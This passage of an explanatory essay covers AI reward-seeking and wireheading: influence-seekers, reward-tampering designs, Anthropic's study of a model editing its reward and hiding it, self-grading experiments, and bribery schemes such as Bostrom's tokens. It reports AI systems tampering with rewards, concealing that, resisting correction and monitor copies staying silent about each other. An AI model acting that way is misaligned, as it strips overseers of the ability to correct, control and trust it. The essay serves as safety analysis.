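The rats' trained response to the whisker cue is the closest thing they have to such a belief. Someone who took over only the two cue keys could have steered a rat, at least until the response faded.

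### Systems that want something close to reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might pursue something close to reward instead of reward itself. Training preserves some patterns of behaviour and removes others. A "fitness-seeker" is an AI that aims for its own patterns to be preserved, or for something that closely leads to this. One example is a reward-seeker, which aims for a high reward on its current task.

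Another possible fitness-seeker cares only about the credit that its current action will receive. In basic policy-gradient training, this credit is the "return", the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end of the task and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and this AI behaves like a reward-seeker. If developers score each action separately, the AI may do worse on the whole task to get a higher score for its next action. This could make it safer, because seizing power in a single action is hard.

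An "influence-seeker" is more worrying. It wants developers to deploy it, and will give up reward to achieve this. Redwood Research illustrates the difference with an "honest test", in which developers offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows that developers will see the problem and may not deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline, because taking the reward would put its deployment at risk.

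An operator therefore could not bribe an influence-seeking AI with reward, but could threaten to take the AI out of use. That threat would give the AI a reason to behave well and an equally good reason to hide anything that might alarm the operator. It would also stop working once the AI became powerful enough that nobody could take it out of use.

The same difference matters when developers use one copy of an AI to monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor will probably report the other copy's misbehaviour if reporting earns a reward. An influence-seeking monitor might keep quiet, since a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies.

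Redwood Research worries that developers could accidentally produce influence-seekers. If they find a reward-seeker and train it until it passes their tests, it may learn to hide its goals. The argument is theoretical, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. Honest tests also work only if the AI believes the offer, and it may well suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves.

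## When an agent can reach its own reward signal

Talwar's rats and Olds's rats had the same kind of electrode in the brain, but Olds's rats could trigger the pulse themselves by pressing a lever. A rat with a lever has no reason to cross a room for a pulse it can get where it is. Talwar's rats could not reach the laptop that sent the commands, so they could get a pulse only by doing what the operator wanted.

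Which rat an AI resembles depends on whether it can reach its reward signal. An AI that can edit files, run code or influence its grader may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. Similarly, Byrnes expects an AI that wants its reward button pressed to try to seize the button.

### What counts as wireheading

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term "wireheading" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. Niven's wireheads have an implant that stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains, and most of them die because they neglect everything else. His stories cite experiments in which rats pressed a lever until they died, but the real results were more mixed.

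An AI that wireheads acts on its reward channel, the physical or software path by which the reward reaches it, instead of doing its task. It is not always obvious where the channel ends and the task begins. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explores this in *Defining AI wireheading* with an imaginary AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. The AI could:

1. rewrite the internal counter that records its reward;
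2. alter the wire that feeds the counter;
3. threaten the people who decide what signal to send down the wire;
4. take over the world's barometers and set them all to a high reading;
5. build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air;
6. fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong considers everything on this list clear wireheading except filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. That would be a disaster nobody wanted, but it would raise the pressure of the atmosphere and not just the readings. He proposes that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring the intended goal instead of pursuing the goal itself, and the manipulation stops the channel from measuring the goal. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

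The domes show that this definition has no precise boundary. A single dome around the whole planet would not be wireheading, but the small domes could grow and merge until they formed one. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so this doubtful case may never arise. A case that is harder to dismiss comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. Armstrong would probably not call this wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. He would be more inclined to use the term if an AI found a similar trick in a game about running a city, where the score is supposed to reflect many different things.

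The definition also depends on whose goal is in question. Olds wanted his rats to press the lever, so they were wireheading only relative to the needs, such as food and water, that the brain's reward system normally serves. Redwood Research trained models until they cheated by editing the tests. This is a clearer case because the tests were a narrow measure of whether the code worked.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a good reason to separate wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, which is that it needs a different remedy. A reward that better matched the real goal would stop the boat from circling, but it would not stop an AI that can overwrite its reward signal. That AI's developers need to keep it away from the signal or remove its motive for interfering.

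### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse that motive formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that takes in information about the world and outputs the reward, from tampering with its inputs. An agent can tamper with the function by changing the program, its output, or the feedback that people use to correct it. As an example of tampering with inputs, a self-driving car might discover that a fault in its GPS receiver makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

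Everitt and colleagues give Olds's rats as a real example of tampering with the reward function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) instead compares the rat's lever to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control what it observes, which would make it a case of input tampering. The first classification seems better, because the current bypasses the rat's senses and acts directly on its reward system, without deceiving the rat into thinking it has found food.

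To show why an agent would tamper, Everitt and colleagues use a simple grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is:

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want only diamonds, so they intend a = 1 and b = −1. But stepping on certain squares flips a or b between 1 and −1. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. An agent that does the intended task brings in the diamond and gets a reward of 1. An agent that first flips b to 1 can bring in everything and get 1 + 2 = 3. Aiming for as much reward as possible is enough to make an agent prefer this, even without craving or ill will.

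The grid also has a square for the user, which resets a and b to their intended values. If a and b start at values that wrongly favour rocks, the agent has a reason to walk around the user. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, because the designers assumed that the agent would let the user correct it.

In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, much like taping pictures to a camera lens. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the fake diamonds keep the agent from seeing where it is going, but if they have separate cameras, the agent can raise its reward this way and still see clearly.

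#### Designs that remove the motive

An agent has no reason to change its reward function if it judges its plans by the function it has now. An ordinary reward-maximising agent and this alternative differ only in a subscript:

ordinary agent: maximise Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

alternative: maximise Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time, and k is the time at which the agent plans. With the intended values of a and b, the alternative agent would score the plan of flipping b and bringing in everything at 1 − 2 = −1. It would give a higher score to fetching the diamond and leaving b alone.

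This creates a new problem, because an agent that looks ahead will realise that if someone changes its reward function, it will later work against what it wants now. So it has a motive to protect the function, even from people who want to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present function. It neither flips the values nor avoids the user. But it doesn't prepare for a change, and may leave itself unable to do what the new function rewards.

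Another design treats the right reward function as an unknown fact about what the user wants, and the user's feedback as evidence. The agent gains nothing by faking that feedback, because fake feedback wouldn't help it learn what the user wants. But it may seek more evidence than the user is willing to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user. It could also learn the wrong reward function if the designers misjudge how feedback relates to what people want.

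To deal with false inputs, developers could base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to the lens would not believe that the diamond was there. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when those beliefs are patterns inside a neural network.

These designs are useful because they do not depend on the agent being too weak to tamper. However, Everitt and colleagues derive them for agents that maximise an objective written by their designers, and leave the development of practical methods to later work. If Turner is right that training does not necessarily give a system the goal of getting reward, developers cannot apply these designs to a language model just by changing a subscript in its objective.

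### Tampering by language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first to demonstrate that a language model could begin to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating in increasingly serious ways. In the earliest, it could echo a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Finally, they gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that set its reward, but did not train it on this task.

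The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in seven of these it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering a lot but did not eliminate it.

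The researchers made tampering easier by rewarding dishonesty in the earlier tasks, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for its plans. Anthropic made no claim about how often models would tamper in ordinary use. The study is now mainly of historical interest as proof that milder cheating can lead to tampering.

#### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use models to evaluate their own work, which can put the reward channel directly in a model's hands. Africa and Ting first worked out when a reward-maximising agent should prefer controlling the channel to doing the task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that manipulating the channel always earns 1, that doing the task earns at most some smaller amount r, and that the agent can manipulate the channel at any time. If γ sets how much later rewards count, then:

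always manipulating = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

doing the task once, then manipulating ≤ r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, which is always positive. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, always manipulating has a value of 10, and doing the task even once lowers this to at most 9.8.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can always manipulate the channel. Suppose instead that the operator catches the agent the first time and shuts it down. The agent then earns a total of 1 from manipulation, whereas it could earn up to 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 from honest work. So the proof applies to an agent that has secure control of its reward.

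Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds of training, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** The model answered, and an external measure of its answer set the reward.
- **Honest:** The model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
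- **Selfgrade:** The model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, a score for how closely a summary matches a reference text, was only about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

The researchers also calculated grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so most of the inflation appeared even when the grades earned no reward. Control of the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the Honest condition. Africa and Ting suggest that the problem is worse where the right answer is less clear.

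Llama's poor summaries in the Selfgrade condition are unsurprising, because nothing rewarded it for writing good ones. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can tamper with its reward and also do the task.

The result also does not show that either model wanted reward, because this kind of training would have made high grades more common either way. This makes the experiment more relevant to control, since the operator lost the use of the reward signal without the model needing a goal of its own.

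Both models are tiny by current standards. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, for instance to persuade developers to deploy it.

### Bostrom's secret reward tokens

An operator could reward an AI with something it cannot make for itself, instead of guarding the reward channel. Nick Bostrom proposed such a scheme in *Superintelligence*, and a commentary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes the main passage. Before creating the AI, the developers generate secret sequences of numbers, which Bostrom calls "cryptographic reward tokens", and they make obtaining these tokens the AI's highest goal. The AI could not produce a token by overwriting a counter. The operator hands out tokens steadily while the AI cooperates, and stores the rest where they can be destroyed quickly if the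 AI tries to take them.

An AI might still risk its next token on a long-term plan to get thousands more. To discourage this, Bostrom makes the first token worth 99% of all the utility the AI could ever get, and the second worth 99% of what is left. If the maximum is 1, the first token gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.0099, so after two tokens the AI has 0.9999 and very little to gain from the rest.

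Suppose that cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing the next token, rebelling carries a 2% risk, and losing a token ends the payments. For an AI that is waiting for its first token:

- Cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if no second token ever comes.
- Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if it wins the AI every other token.

The AI therefore cooperates, though by a margin of only 0.0001. The 1% has to cover every reason why an AI that behaved well might not get its reward. If the AI puts that risk at 3%, cooperating is worth at most 0.97. Rebelling is now worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the AI rebels. For the AI to cooperate, the chance that the operator rewards good behavior has to be higher than the AI's chance of stealing the token.

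Bostrom doubted that people are this dependable. The operator might change their mind, raise the standard, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. Together these risks could exceed the risk of trying to seize the tokens, especially for an unconfined AI. His point that people must be able to recognise good outcomes applies here too.

IEET's commentary includes the further objection that the AI might suspect it is in a computer simulation, but Bostrom thought this suspicion might make the scheme more workable. An AI that wanted only a few tokens might cooperate in case whoever ran the simulation was rewarding cooperation.

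Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would be a lasting solution, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Bostrom's scheme also has a more immediate problem, which is that developers must give an AI one precisely defined desire, and nobody knows how to do that with a system whose goals come from training.

### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

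An operator who controls an agent with tokens or brain stimulation has power over it by keeping it short of something it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that if an AI has picked up an unintended desire that takes little to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores, developers should instead satisfy it as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

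Redwood Research compares an AI that wants high scores to a hungry dog. The dog does what its trainer asks when that is the best way to get food, but hunger makes it less helpful if the trainer can't see it or there is spilled food nearby. The AI may work well on tasks that people can check, but cut corners on safety research that they can't. If it were guaranteed a high score, it could focus on the research, provided that it also had some wish to help.

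Redwood Research's main example is Alex, a fictional AI from an essay by Ajeya Cotra. Alex's developers train it against any misbehavior they catch, which gradually teaches it to misbehave in ways they won't notice. In Redwood Research's version, the developers first study what Alex wants and find that it would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of getting 0. They then give it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. The developers lose little by doing this, because Alex doesn't care whether the resulting update ever reaches the deployed model.

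Such an AI would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than about 0.99 times the chance that its developers would keep rewarding it. If it were 90% sure of being rewarded, it would need to be more than 89% sure of succeeding. As with Bostrom's tokens, this depends on whether the AI trusts its developers, but it can more easily believe they will give a reward that takes almost nothing to provide.

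One objection is that a satisfied AI might be lazy. Some of Redwood Research's reviewers thought this almost certain, while others could not see why it would happen. Developers can test for laziness and might be able to train it away, but the training could also teach the AI to want more. The proposal depends on the AI having a desire that can be fully satisfied, and only some of Olds's rats ever seemed fully satisfied.

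A more serious worry is that the AI may have other motivations. If 90% of its motivation is an easily satisfied desire for reward and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first could leave the desire for power to drive its behavior. Redwood Research accepts that this would sometimes be a decisive reason against the proposal. Developers would have to be fairly sure that an AI had no ambitious hidden goals, and if they could establish that reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem of controlling it.

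They also have to find out what the AI wants, which Redwood Research considers probably the biggest obstacle at present. It suggests offering an AI repeated choices between a guaranteed payment and a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most. When the post's author tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, offering $50 to a charity as the guaranteed payment, the model generally denied having such preferences. That could be true, or the model could have concluded that admitting to them would look bad. The author had shown it a draft of the proposal, so its answers are weak evidence either way.

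*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests a way to buy off more ambitious AIs as well. An AI that wants as many resources as possible, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only for more than half the universe. Developers could instead try to train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, for example with the utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, u never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough to beat that, since 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is just over 0.5. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

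This AI's wants don't have to be cheap to satisfy, but it does have to dislike risk, and developers can't be sure that training will make it do so. If they make it too averse to risk, it may prefer stealing a few dollars with near certainty to earning a larger sum that it might not receive. No promised payment would be enough to keep an AI from rebelling if it thought it was more likely to succeed than to get paid.
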